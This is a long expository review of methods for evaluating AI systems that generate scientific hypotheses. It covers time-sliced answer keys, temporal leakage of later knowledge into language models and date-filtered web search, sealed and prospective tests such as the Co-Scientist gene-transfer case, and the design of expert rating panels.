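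A method that does well on Swanson's cases can do poorly on a larger test. One of Crichton and colleagues' neural methods had the best median rank on Swanson's cases, at 4. But on a larger, time-sliced set of gene and protein interactions, its mean reciprocal rank was less than half that of the Jaccard index, a simple measure of how much two terms' appearances overlap. Another of their networks, also tested on Swanson's cases, did beat the Jaccard index on the larger set.

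The choice of answer key can also change how methods rank. Henry and McInnes (2019), in *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery*, compared several ranking methods on two keys. On the first, which counted any two terms that appeared close together in an abstract, the simplest method clearly did best. It counts the connecting terms between A and C. A more elaborate method was only slightly better than random on that key, but it came first on the other, which used relations extracted by SemRep. Henry and McInnes could not tell whether this reflected the methods or biases in the keys. A developer who tried both keys could report only the better result, so a reader should ask for results on at least two keys and for the score of the simple count.

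### What a match means

All these measures count a match as a success, but a match only means that somebody later published the two terms together. Moreau argues that very few such pairs are discoveries. Medline links Ebola virus to professional burnout, for example, and Alzheimer's disease to the elderly. A system would deserve no credit for predicting the second pair. A joint mention also doesn't show the direction of the effect, as in the chlorpromazine case.

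In *Mining impactful discoveries from the biomedical literature*, Moreau, Hardiman and colleagues (2024) took 100 random pairs from an ordinary time-sliced key to estimate how many were real discoveries. One author looked up each pair without knowing which method had produced it. He judged 20 to be discoveries and 47 not to be, and could not decide about 33. These figures rest on one person's judgement. The key was probably better than most, because it contained only the 9,092 most frequent pairs.

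If the same 20% held for Preiss and Stevenson's matches, a user would have to read about 3,000 candidates per discovery instead of 615. The true number may be lower, because their answer key used extracted relations, which are more reliable than joint mentions.

Errors in the other direction are harder to measure. A proposal without a match may be false, but it may also be true and untested, or so obvious that nobody published it. Suppose two systems each propose 100 treatments. Twenty of the first system's proposals would work, and they are in popular fields, where researchers test half of them within ten years. Forty of the second system's would work, but they are in neglected fields, where researchers test one in ten. Even if the key includes only successful treatments, the first system gets ten matches and the second gets four, so time-slicing would rank the worse system first.

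Pyysalo and colleagues tried time-slicing but dropped it because they couldn't tell chance mentions from real biological links in their data. Dropping it seems too strict, since testing on five targets also has serious problems. A noisy test on a million links can at least show that a system does no better than counting connecting terms, and a developer can run both kinds of test.

### Better answer keys

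Researchers have tried three ways to make matches more meaningful. Sybrandt, Shtutman and Safro proposed the first, candidate ranking, in 2018. They mixed real links that appeared later with an equal number of random pairs that never appeared in their data, and measured how well a system ranked the real links above the random pairs. One version used 1,448 links from papers with at least 100 citations, so that a high score would reflect important findings rather than just any mention.

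Henry and McInnes found that the two groups were too easy to tell apart. The first terms in the highly cited pairs appeared in Medline about 12 times as often, on average, as the first terms in the random pairs, so a system could score well just by preferring popular subjects. For more than half of the real links in the dataset, the two terms had also appeared together in Medline before the cutoff, although the database of extracted relations had missed these links.

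The equal mix also makes scores look better. Suppose a system accepts 80% of real links and 10% of random pairs. In an equal mix, 89% of what it accepts is real. In the more realistic dataset that Henry and McInnes built, where about nine pairs in 10,000 are real, the figure would be 0.7%.

Tyagin and Safro (2024), in *Dyport*, addressed some of these faults by using links from eight expert-maintained databases and keeping only those that also appear in Medline abstracts. For every real link, they made ten false ones by replacing one of the two concepts with another of the same type, so that a system can't succeed just by pairing drugs with diseases. Any such test needs false pairs, because otherwise a system could score well by answering yes every time. When they tested BioGPT, a biomedical language model from 2022, it gave no clear answer for about 40% of pairs and answered yes to nearly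 all the others, whether real or false.

Dyport also gives every link an importance weight, which is the average of its percentile ranks on six measures. These include how often later papers mention the link, how often other papers cite those papers, and how much the link helps a model predict the next year's links. Tyagin and Safro scored six systems separately on links of low, medium and high importance. Important links tended to be harder to predict, so a system's average score over all links tends to overstate how well it predicts the important ones.

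The source of the links mattered even more. The strongest system, AGATHA, had an AUC of 0.89 on links that a program had extracted from text, 0.72 on Dyport's links, and 0.58 on expert-maintained links that did not appear in abstracts. Random ordering would score 0.5, not far below the last figure, although Tyagin and Safro had no dates for those links and so could not apply a cutoff. A system trained on extracted text seems to be best at predicting what the same extraction program will produce next.

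Each weight is an average of six measures. Apart from mentions and citations, these measures have almost no correlation with one another, so it is unclear what their average represents. The weights also describe a link's influence on later research, not its value to patients. Calculating them requires later data; in the main experiment, the links dated from 2016 and the weights from 2022. The weights can therefore be used to test a system on past discoveries, but they cannot be calculated for a new hypothesis.

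Moreau and colleagues took the third approach, identifying discoveries by their effect on the literature. They calculated how strongly each pair of concepts was associated each year, smoothed the figures over five years, and kept the pairs with an exceptional jump. For example, spinal muscular atrophy and oligonucleotides (short strands of genetic material) had both been in Medline since the early 1950s, but their association jumped in 2016, when a drug of this type succeeded in a trial. The best version of the method dated eight of 12 well-known discoveries about brain and nerve diseases to within three years of the correct date.

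In the blind check described above, 35 of 100 random pairs from this method were discoveries, compared with 20 of 100 from the ordinary key. That difference could be due to chance. Among the 100 top-ranked pairs from each method, the counts were 31 and 15, which is stronger evidence of an improvement. Still, most pairs in the improved key were not clear discoveries.

The method also detects discoveries late and favours popular subjects. The first jump comes on average 7.6 years after the two concepts first appear together, so recent discoveries are missing. Moreau and colleagues excluded any pair with fewer than 100 joint mentions, but they acknowledge that the discoveries that matter most for LBD may be rare and overlooked. The neglected 1973 report on magnesium and migraine shows how long a useful finding can go without a jump.

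### Predicting where scientists will look

*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that time-slicing partly measures scientists' attention. Sourati and Evans built a network from papers, linking authors, materials, drugs and properties and ignoring most of the text. A program then took random walks through the network. From a property such as "thermoelectric", it might move to a scientist who had published on it, then to a material that the scientist had studied in another paper, and so on. Materials that often appeared near the property on these walks became the predictions.

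The top 50 predictions for three properties of energy materials, with a cutoff in 2001, were on average twice as precise as those of an earlier model trained on the text of abstracts. For about 4,000 existing drugs and 100 diseases, precision was 43% higher. The gain was largest for COVID-19. By the end of 2020, 38% of the drugs predicted by one version of the method were in clinical trials for the disease, compared with 10% for the text model.

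In that last test, a drug counted as a correct prediction if it entered a trial, whatever the trial found. Hydroxychloroquine therefore counted as correct, although large trials found that it did not help patients in hospital. Sourati and Evans acknowledge that their models succeed by "predicting human predictions and the scientists who will make them". Across the 100 diseases, the models' precision was also much higher where the relevant drugs already appeared often in the literature (a correlation of 0.74).

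The predictions can still contain information about nature, because experts tend to study what they have reason to think will work, so their attention is some evidence of what is true. Part of the gain also came from something other than knowing about people. A version of the method whose walks almost ignored authors still did substantially better than the text model, which Sourati and Evans suspect was misled by vague words in abstracts. But when adding authors improves a time-slicing score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the system has become better at judging which hypotheses are true or only at guessing which ones people will try.

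Sourati and Evans can also run their method in reverse, to look for promising pairs far from where scientists are working. They call these "alien" hypotheses and expect that nobody would otherwise pursue them until the distant future. Time-slicing would count nearly all of them as wrong, at least for the first few decades, so a system that specialises in neglected ideas needs another kind of test. For any other system, testers can measure the effect of popularity by adding a baseline that ranks candidates only by how often they appear in the literature. If the system barely beats this baseline, its score reflects popularity.

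Hindsight can also enter through a system's settings, as it can with the random-walk method. In *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026) reran the thermoelectric and COVID-19 tests with different numbers of walks. Too few walks gave an incomplete picture of the network, but beyond some point more walks could make the predictions worse. The best number varied from task to task, and a developer can usually identify it only after seeing the later discoveries.

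Wu and colleagues propose choosing the number of walks without using later discoveries. They rank the candidate materials twice, once by closeness to the word "thermoelectric" and once by closeness to materials already known to be thermoelectric at the cutoff, and add walks until the two rankings stop becoming more similar. On a measure of how many later discoveries the longer lists recovered, this method came within 1.9 percentage points, on average, of the best choice in hindsight. Any developer can take a similar approach by choosing every setting on one period, such as one with a cutoff in 1995, and reporting the score from a later period not used to choose them.

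## Keeping later knowledge out of the test

Time-slicing works only if the system has no information from after the cutoff date. This was easy to ensure with older LBD programs. Preiss and Stevenson's program used only the Medline records they loaded into it, and every record had a date, so they could keep out later research by leaving out the records from after 2005.

A language model, by contrast, retains information from its training text, and nobody can reliably remove the part that came after a chosen date. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If testers in 2026 give a current model only papers from before 2006, it has still been trained on about twenty years of later papers, and it may "predict" a discovery by recalling it. This is temporal leakage, in which information from after the chosen date reaches a system that is supposed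 to predict without it.

### How the answer gets in

Suppose testers want to know whether an AI scientist could have predicted in March 2020 that dexamethasone would help patients with COVID-19. That June, a large British trial found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen. The system could learn of this result in five ways.

| Route | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Training data | The model's training text included thousands of articles about the trial |
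| Web search | A search limited to pages from before April 2020 returns a later page with the wrong date |
| Edited pages | An encyclopedia entry on dexamethasone from 2005 now has a paragraph on COVID-19 |
| Search ranking | Every page is old, but those on dexamethasone come first because of what people have looked for since |
| Choice of question | The testers ask about dexamethasone because they know it worked, and leave out the drugs that failed |

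The last route is easy to overlook because it can occur even if the system never sees a later document. A fair test must also include drugs that failed, just as Dyport needed false pairs.

### Putting the dates in order

Three dates determine whether a model's training could have included the answer. Each row below is a timeline, read from left to right.

| Earliest | Middle | Latest | What the training data may contain |
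|---|---|---|---|
| Model's knowledge ends | Test cutoff | Result becomes public | Nothing from after the test cutoff |
| Test cutoff | Model's knowledge ends | Result becomes public | Later hints of the result, but not the result |
| Test cutoff | Result becomes public | Model's knowledge ends | The result |

Only the first order is safe. In the second, the model can't recall the result, but its training data includes material from after the earlier date, so testers should date its prediction from its knowledge cutoff instead.

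A result's date should be the day it first became public. For many papers, that is the date of a preprint or conference talk, which can be a year or more before the journal's date. Developers give only approximate knowledge cutoffs, so a margin of several months between the cutoff and the result's date is sensible.

### HindSight and its six-month overlap

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) applied time-slicing to ideas for AI research, where follow-up papers appear within months. It compared two systems built on the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first read a recent paper, looked for open problems and proposed a method. It could also search for other papers from before June 2023. The second received only a topic name and a request for an idea. Each system produced 100 ideas across the same ten topics.

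The answer key held 27,589 AI papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. A program measured how similar each idea was to each paper, and a paper counted as a match if it was among the 20 closest and its similarity was at least 0.96. Every paper had an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference

An idea received the score of its best match, or zero if nothing matched. Jiang also had the language model Qwen3-32B rate the ideas from 1 to 10.

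| | With literature search | Topic name only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| AI judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| AI judge's novelty rating | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The judge's overall ratings did not differ significantly between the two systems (p = 0.584), although one system's HindSight score was 2.5 times as high as the other's. For the system with literature search, the judge's novelty ratings correlated negatively with HindSight scores (−0.29), so ideas the judge rated as more original tended to resemble later papers less. For the other system the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance. The judge rated one of that system's ideas, a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, 8 out of 10, but it matched no later paper.

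However, Jiang writes that the model's knowledge cutoff should fall after the test cutoff, with a safety margin, but it should fall before. The test window opens in June 2023 and lasts 30 months, and Llama's knowledge runs to December 2023, so its training data may have included papers from the first six months. In Jiang's main example of a success, an idea for controlling image generators matched IP-Adapter, a method with 1,397 citations whose paper came out in August 2023, within those six months.

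The fault weakens any claim about foresight, so we can't take 81% as the share of ideas that anticipated later research. The model may have recalled some of them. The fault affects the comparison between the systems less, because both used the same model and could recall the same research. Some doubt remains, because only one system read papers from early 2023, and reading them could have prompted the model to recall follow-up papers. The judge's failure to separate the systems doesn't depend on the dates.

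Jiang could remove much of the problem by rescoring the same 200 ideas against only papers from 2024 onwards. Many would probably still match at least one, since the ideas from the system with literature search matched nine papers each on average. But the model would still have had a six-month head start on those papers.

The judge's training data might have contributed to the negative correlation. The judge, Qwen3-32B, came out in 2025, so it was probably trained on many of the papers in the answer key. It might have rated an idea as less original only because the idea resembled one of those papers. Ruling this out would require a judge with an early knowledge cutoff too.

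Two other choices affect the size of the scores. The ratio between the two systems' means rises from 1.1 to 3.8 as the similarity threshold goes from 0.93 to 0.965, and Jiang chose 0.96 after comparing the results. The search-based system scored higher throughout that range, but the "2.5 times" figure depends on the threshold. Jiang also picked topics that had at least 100 papers in the later pool. Somebody choosing topics in June 2023 would not have known which ones would grow, and an idea in a crowded field is more likely to resemble a later paper.

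*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the safe order. Its system read AI papers from 2024 and 2025 in two-month batches and proposed hypotheses after each batch. The answer key started with papers from 2025. The model that wrote the hypotheses had a knowledge cutoff before the second quarter of 2025, so most of the key was new to it, though papers from the first months of that year may not have been. A later paper matched 5.8% of the hypotheses, compared with 3.0% when the model received all the papers at once. The matching papers appeared 404 days later on average.

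The gap between 5.8% and HindSight's 81% doesn't measure leakage, because Tao and colleagues defined a match much more strictly, requiring a similar problem, method and predicted result. They too chose topics partly by the number of later papers on them.

### What date-filtered search lets through

Many AI scientists also search the web, and testers often rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filtering with 393 questions about world events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers. The researchers searched for pages dated before each question opened, and an AI model scored each page for later information. Its scores matched those of human readers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the rest differed by one step.

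| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave strong evidence of the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some publishers had updated old pages, such as a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. In other cases, the article contained no later information but the rest of the page did. A 2016 article, for example, appeared with a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an answer. One question was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, and a timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025 listed no war.

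El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by having a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page stating the answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The model scored 0.24 without any pages, 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly, so all of the improvement came from leakage. These were the worst-affected questions, and the average distortion in a full test would be smaller.

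Scientific papers change less than news sites, but the pages that display them can reveal later work. PubMed's page for a 2010 article, for example, lists later articles that cite it. Testers can avoid this by downloading a dated copy of the literature and letting the system search only that copy. If they use a live search engine to rank the stored pages, as one forecasting benchmark does, later knowledge can still affect the ranking.

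### Detecting leakage and correcting for it

The usual check for memorised answers looks for a drop in a model's scores on events after its knowledge cutoff, but scores can also drop without leakage, because a model has fresher background knowledge about events soon after its cutoff than about those a year later. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came after each model's cutoff, so that none could have been memorised. Four of the five still failed the check. Zhang and Stadie also prove that a model's forecasts and the outcomes alone can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, however many questions there are, so similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a test is free of leakage either.

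A little leakage of later knowledge can distort a score considerably. Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know the result gives a drug a 20% chance of working, and it works. The squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If a faint memory of the result moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.16. Leakage lowers the error most when the outcome was a surprise, and testers of AI scientists like to use surprising discoveries.

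Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to measure the inflation. One is to look for a sudden jump in performance at the knowledge cutoff, since background knowledge fades gradually but memorised answers stop at that date. This measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can miss leakage if the stated date is wrong or the model absorbed little about the latest events. The other is to subtract the change in performance of a second model whose training could not have included the answers. This works only if the second model's background knowledge fades in the same way. When they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the second model, the estimated leakage rose, as they had expected from a poor match.

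They tested the jump method by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's articles about forecasting questions stated the outcomes. The method found a jump of 0.052 in that copy and 0.012 in the clean one. But the true inflation averaged only 0.024 per affected question, so the method can detect a leak and still overstate its size.

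Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff and no significant leakage in the others. Their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so the other models may still have some leakage. These methods also need hundreds of yes-or-no questions with dated answers, and few areas of medicine have that many.

Another approach is to check the system's answers for later knowledge. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 500 tasks about the future of AI research, with a fixed library of earlier papers and no web access. The researchers then checked 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 for the names of papers, methods or datasets that did not exist at the cutoff. They examined the 117 suspicious mentions by hand and confirmed none as leakage.

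That result is reassuring about blatant leaks, but an answer counted as a leak only if it named something identifiable and treated it as already existing. A model that remembered a successful method and presented it as its own proposal, in general terms, would have passed. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure contamination in the training data, though they chose models with cutoffs before the test period. They also took more care than most in choosing questions, building the tasks from trends visible before the cutoff and having people check that each answer could reasonably have been inferred at the time.

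### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction such as "use only information from before 2016". To follow it, a model must at least know which facts came before 2016. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 to sort historical events whose dates it had already given correctly. It always sorted two events correctly, sorted five correctly 45% of the time, and never sorted 20 correctly. GPT-5 did far better, and put lists of American presidents in perfect order at its medium and high reasoning settings.

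Newer models may therefore have largely solved the dating problem, but knowing when something happened is different from reasoning as if it hadn't happened. A doctor who knows a trial's results and their date would still struggle to say what probability she would have given those results beforehand.

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured how much later information still influenced forecasts after such an instruction. They split each model's explanation of a forecast into separate claims, found when each claim first became public, and weighted each claim by how much it moved the forecast. On questions from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, later information made up 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0% of the weight in three models. On questions where the answer could not have leaked through training, the figures were 0.6% or less. Adding date-filtered search raised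 the first three figures to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%.

A correction called TimeSPEC checks the date of every claim, searches again to replace claims that are too recent, and has the model write its final forecast from only the approved claims. This reduced leakage to between 0.8% and 1.8%. However, the method checks only the claims that the model writes down. A model that has memorized the outcome could support it with only old evidence, and every claim would pass. An instruction to ignore later knowledge is easy to add and may help, but testers shouldn't rely on it.

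### Three stronger remedies

It is safer to make sure that the answer was never available to the model.

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A model with an early knowledge cutoff | Testers can use many past discoveries at once | They learn about an old model, not the one they want to use |
| A sealed result, which a laboratory has but hasn't published | Testers can examine a current model today | Few exist, and somebody who knows the answer usually writes the question |
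| A prospective test, with predictions recorded before anyone knows the result | The answer can't leak because nobody has it | Testers have to wait |

Testers can get an early cutoff by using an older model or by training one only on text from before a chosen date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman call the second option secure but computationally demanding, and it requires documents with clear dates. In medicine, a model whose knowledge ends in 2023 leaves about three years of later results to test against, which is enough for many cell experiments but not for most new drugs. A 2010 cutoff would leave enough time, but the model would have much less text to learn from, and its score would be weak evidence of how well a current system performs.

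### The sealed result on gene transfer

In the best-known sealed test, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis matched an unpublished finding by Penadés's team. The finding concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but has no tail, the part that a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) uses to inject DNA into a cell. The team wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs come to appear in very different species when phage tails usually fit only certain bacteria.

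Their experiments had shown that the shells leave the cell without tails and then attach to tails from various phages, each of which can let them enter different species. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), they had withheld this finding because of a pending patent, and the system received only the research question, the introduction to their paper and its list of references. Co-Scientist proposed that cf-PICIs interact with tails from diverse phages to widen their host range.

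The objection is that the system already had much of the answer. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a *New Scientist* article, reports that the material included the group's 2023 paper, which had shown that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the team thought cf-PICIs took tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that restriction, and the system may have succeeded because it missed the restriction. Penadés agreed that everything had already been published "in different bits", and said the system had put the pieces together.

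Penadés, who receives no funding from Google, also replied that other AI systems failed on the same problem, some even after receiving the paper that described the answer. This is evidence that the background material didn't make the answer obvious to every system. But a system that misses an answer it has just been given isn't very capable, so its failure is weak evidence that the problem was hard.

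The seal seems to have kept the crucial finding out of the training data, since it wasn't public, but it didn't stop knowledge of the answer from shaping the question. People who knew the answer had written the introduction and selected the references, so they had already picked out the relevant papers from millions of others. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026) describes this as "only minimal background information". The amount may have been small, but the selection helped a great deal. As in closed discovery, people had done part of the search in advance. The test is good evidence that Co-Scientist can combine the right papers into a correct hypothesis, but weaker evidence that it would have found those papers by itself.

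It was also a single test. If an expert could list five plausible explanations for a finding, a blind guess would be right one time in five. One correct answer would be unremarkable, but guessing would get six or more out of ten right less than 1% of the time. A stronger version would use ten sealed results from different laboratories, including some experiments that failed. Somebody who didn't know the results would write the questions, and the system would search a full copy of the literature. The organisers would decide beforehand how close an answer must be to count as correct. Each result can be used only until its laboratory publishes it, because later models may learn it in training.

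### Predicting before anyone knows

Prospective tests avoid the leakage problem because the answer doesn't exist yet. Testers can still make them too easy by choosing predictable questions. If nine out of ten drugs for a disease fail in trials, a system that always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time, so testers should compare other systems' scores with that figure.

The main drawback of a prospective test is the wait, since developers may have replaced the model long before the results arrive. But the test takes little extra work for anyone who already keeps a dated record of each new hypothesis. Some cell-culture results could arrive within months, and evaluators can later score the same records against trials.

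## Asking experts to rate hypotheses

A dated record can be checked against a trial ten years later, but a laboratory with 50 hypotheses and enough money to test three has to choose now. Laboratories usually ask experts to rate the hypotheses. A panel can rate 50 in a week or two, and its members may know about unpublished work, such as an abandoned experiment. Their ratings are still a proxy, because they are opinions about a result that nobody has seen.

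### Setting up the panel

Each choice in running a panel protects against a particular kind of error.

| Choice | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Include specialists in the disease, the treatment and the kind of experiment needed | One person's blind spots |
| Leave out people who would gain from the result, or record their interest | Raters favouring their own line of work |
| Mix AI hypotheses with human ones and hide which is which | Enthusiasm for AI, or dislike of it |
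| Put every hypothesis into the same format, at about the same length | Raters mistaking good writing or extra detail for a good idea |
| Use separate scales for novelty, feasibility, probability and importance | A surprising idea getting credit for being true |
| Collect ratings before any discussion | One confident or senior member swaying the rest |
| Give each rater a different random order | Tiredness, and a weak hypothesis looking better after a terrible one |

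Raters can sometimes tell that a hypothesis came from an AI by the kind of idea it is, even when its source is not named. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine language models summaries of the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers themselves. In a pool with equal numbers of AI and human ideas, a rater who guessed "AI" for every idea of this kind would be right about 80% of the time. The problem is worse with LBD systems, because the ABC model works only by connecting separate literatures. Organisers can compare the AI hypotheses with human hypotheses of the same kind. They can also ask raters at the end to guess each source, and check whether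 those who guessed correctly gave different scores.

To match style and length, an editor can rewrite each hypothesis in about 150 words covering the claim, the mechanism, the existing evidence and a possible test. A second person should check that the rewrite hasn't changed the meaning. Telling raters to ignore the writing is easier, but they may not be able to.

Experts should rate each quality separately, and the results should be reported separately too. A hypothesis rated 9 for novelty and 2 for probability has the same average as one rated 4 and 7, but a laboratory would treat them very differently. The wording of each scale should also cover only one quality. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, described the points on their 1–9 scales with care, but the qualities still overlapped. A 9 for novelty meant partly that the hypothesis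 would have "impactful" implications if true, which is a measure of importance. They also told raters that a probable hypothesis should be intuitive, although many true ones are not.

A percentage is better than a point on a scale for rating probability, because people can later compare 15% with what happened, which they can't do with "4 out of 9". Experts could answer the question "If somebody runs the trial described in the record, what is the chance that it confirms the hypothesis?"

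### Scores, comparisons and agreement

Some raters are harsher than others. If one rater gives two hypotheses 7 and 5 and another gives them 4 and 2, they agree on which is better and by how much, but the second scores both three points lower. This doesn't affect the ranking when everyone rates every hypothesis, but when each person rates only a few, a hypothesis can rank higher because it was assigned to lenient raters. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores removes most of the problem, as long as the raters received similar mixes of strong and weak hypotheses.

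Another option is to show two hypotheses at a time and ask which is better on one quality, so that severity no longer matters. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a ranking by giving each hypothesis a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

chance that a rater prefers A = a ÷ (a + b)

If hypothesis A has a strength of 3 and hypothesis B has a strength of 1, raters should prefer A three times out of four. Comparing every pair takes a lot of work, since 50 hypotheses form 1,225 pairs, but a well-chosen fraction of them is enough. Comparisons also can't show whether the top-ranked hypothesis is any good, because one will rank first even if all of them are bad. A panel can use percentages to decide whether any hypothesis deserves a test, and comparisons to choose between close contenders.

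The organisers should then measure how far the raters agree. A raw percentage can mislead. If two raters each reject 90% of hypotheses at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 87% of hypotheses, kappa would be 0.05 ÷ 0.18, or 0.28, which is low.

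Experts often disagree. Bao and colleagues looked at reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, and measured how often two independent sets of reviewers preferred the same paper from a pair. They did so 61% of the time, when tossing coins would give 50%. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.34 between two reviewers. Averaging over k raters helps, according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

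reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average ratings of two panels of the same size. It would be 0.61 for three raters, 0.72 for five and 0.80 for eight. Short hypotheses may need more raters to reach these levels, because raters can't look at results the way reviewers of papers can. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between raters, so if all eight believe the same false theory, their ratings will agree closely but still be wrong.

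### What scientists preferred

Bao and colleagues ran by far the largest survey of scientists' opinions on AI hypotheses. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. For each paper, an AI model summarized the background and the question but left out the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from these summaries, and each author received five that were as different from one another as possible.

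Of the 112,101 scientists who received the invitation, 6,749 (6%) took part. They first had to pass a short test on the rating scales. One question was whether it is more probable that exercise protects the heart or that two litres of soda a day improves older people's memory. After removing incomplete and careless responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

The authors also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to study each hypothesis. One extra point for probability went with a 0.31-point increase in that rating, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

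Authors preferred hypotheses similar to their own, even when the other ratings were equal. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, a hypothesis 0.1 closer to the author's own also received 0.34 points more for probability and 0.23 more for feasibility, but 0.32 less for novelty. Bao and colleagues treat similarity as a source of bias, and it may well be one. But these authors had already studied their own hypotheses and often had data to support them, so they had some reason to think a similar hypothesis was true. Independent experts on the same topics could help separate bias from knowledge.

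Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even when they gave them the same ratings as junior scientists did. The average gap between the least and most cited scientists in a field was small, at 0.16 points, and came mainly from the social sciences, where it was 0.51 points. It was about 0.12 in medicine and 0.06 in biology. Seniority had no clear effect on ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability. Senior scientists may have less room for new projects or less trust in AI, but the survey can't separate these explanations. The result suggests that organisers should ask raters what they think of a hypothesis, not only whether they would work on it.

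A panel can also judge only the hypotheses it receives, and the models rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent. The human authors did so in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In a separate sample of 10,000 journal articles from 2026, the figures were about 1% for people and at most 0.35% for any model. Such hypotheses can be valuable. For example, showing that a common supplement does nothing would save patients money. Organisers can compensate by adding a "no effect" version of some hypotheses to the pool.

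The survey has several limits. Respondents knew the hypotheses came from AI, and some scientists reacted strongly to that, sending inappropriate messages or praise. Those who responded resembled those who didn't in age, publications and citations, but may have differed in their attitude to AI. The 26 models date from 2025 or earlier and had one attempt each, so the ratings may not apply to current models or to systems that revise their ideas, such as Co-Scientist.

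Most importantly, nobody tested the hypotheses. Bao and colleagues call the ratings "ground truth" when assessing AI judges, but the ratings measure only what scientists think. Every rater could give a false hypothesis a 9 for probability.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Testing whether ratings predict results requires carrying out ideas that received low scores as well as high ones. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) began by recruiting more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed these and a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible.

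In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. The researchers chose topics they knew, then received a random idea from those topics without being told its source. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

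| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started with higher scores on all four measures but ended with lower ones. When each idea counts as one average score, the final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' larger drop is clearer, and it was significant on every measure. Neither group did very well. On the effectiveness scale for finished papers, 3 meant about as good as existing methods and 5 meant mixed results.

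Si and colleagues found little sign that the fall came from the people who carried out the AI ideas rather than from the ideas themselves. Random assignment already made this less likely. Reviewers compared each paper with the original plan and gave almost the same score for faithfulness to the AI ideas (6.4 out of 10) and the human ones (6.5). Code quality was equal, at 3.6 out of 5. In both groups, the researchers made about three changes per idea to details such as datasets, but never changed the core method.

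The most serious change affected six AI ideas. Their plans called for people to judge the output, but Si and colleagues switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. Scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for human ideas when the researchers left these six out.

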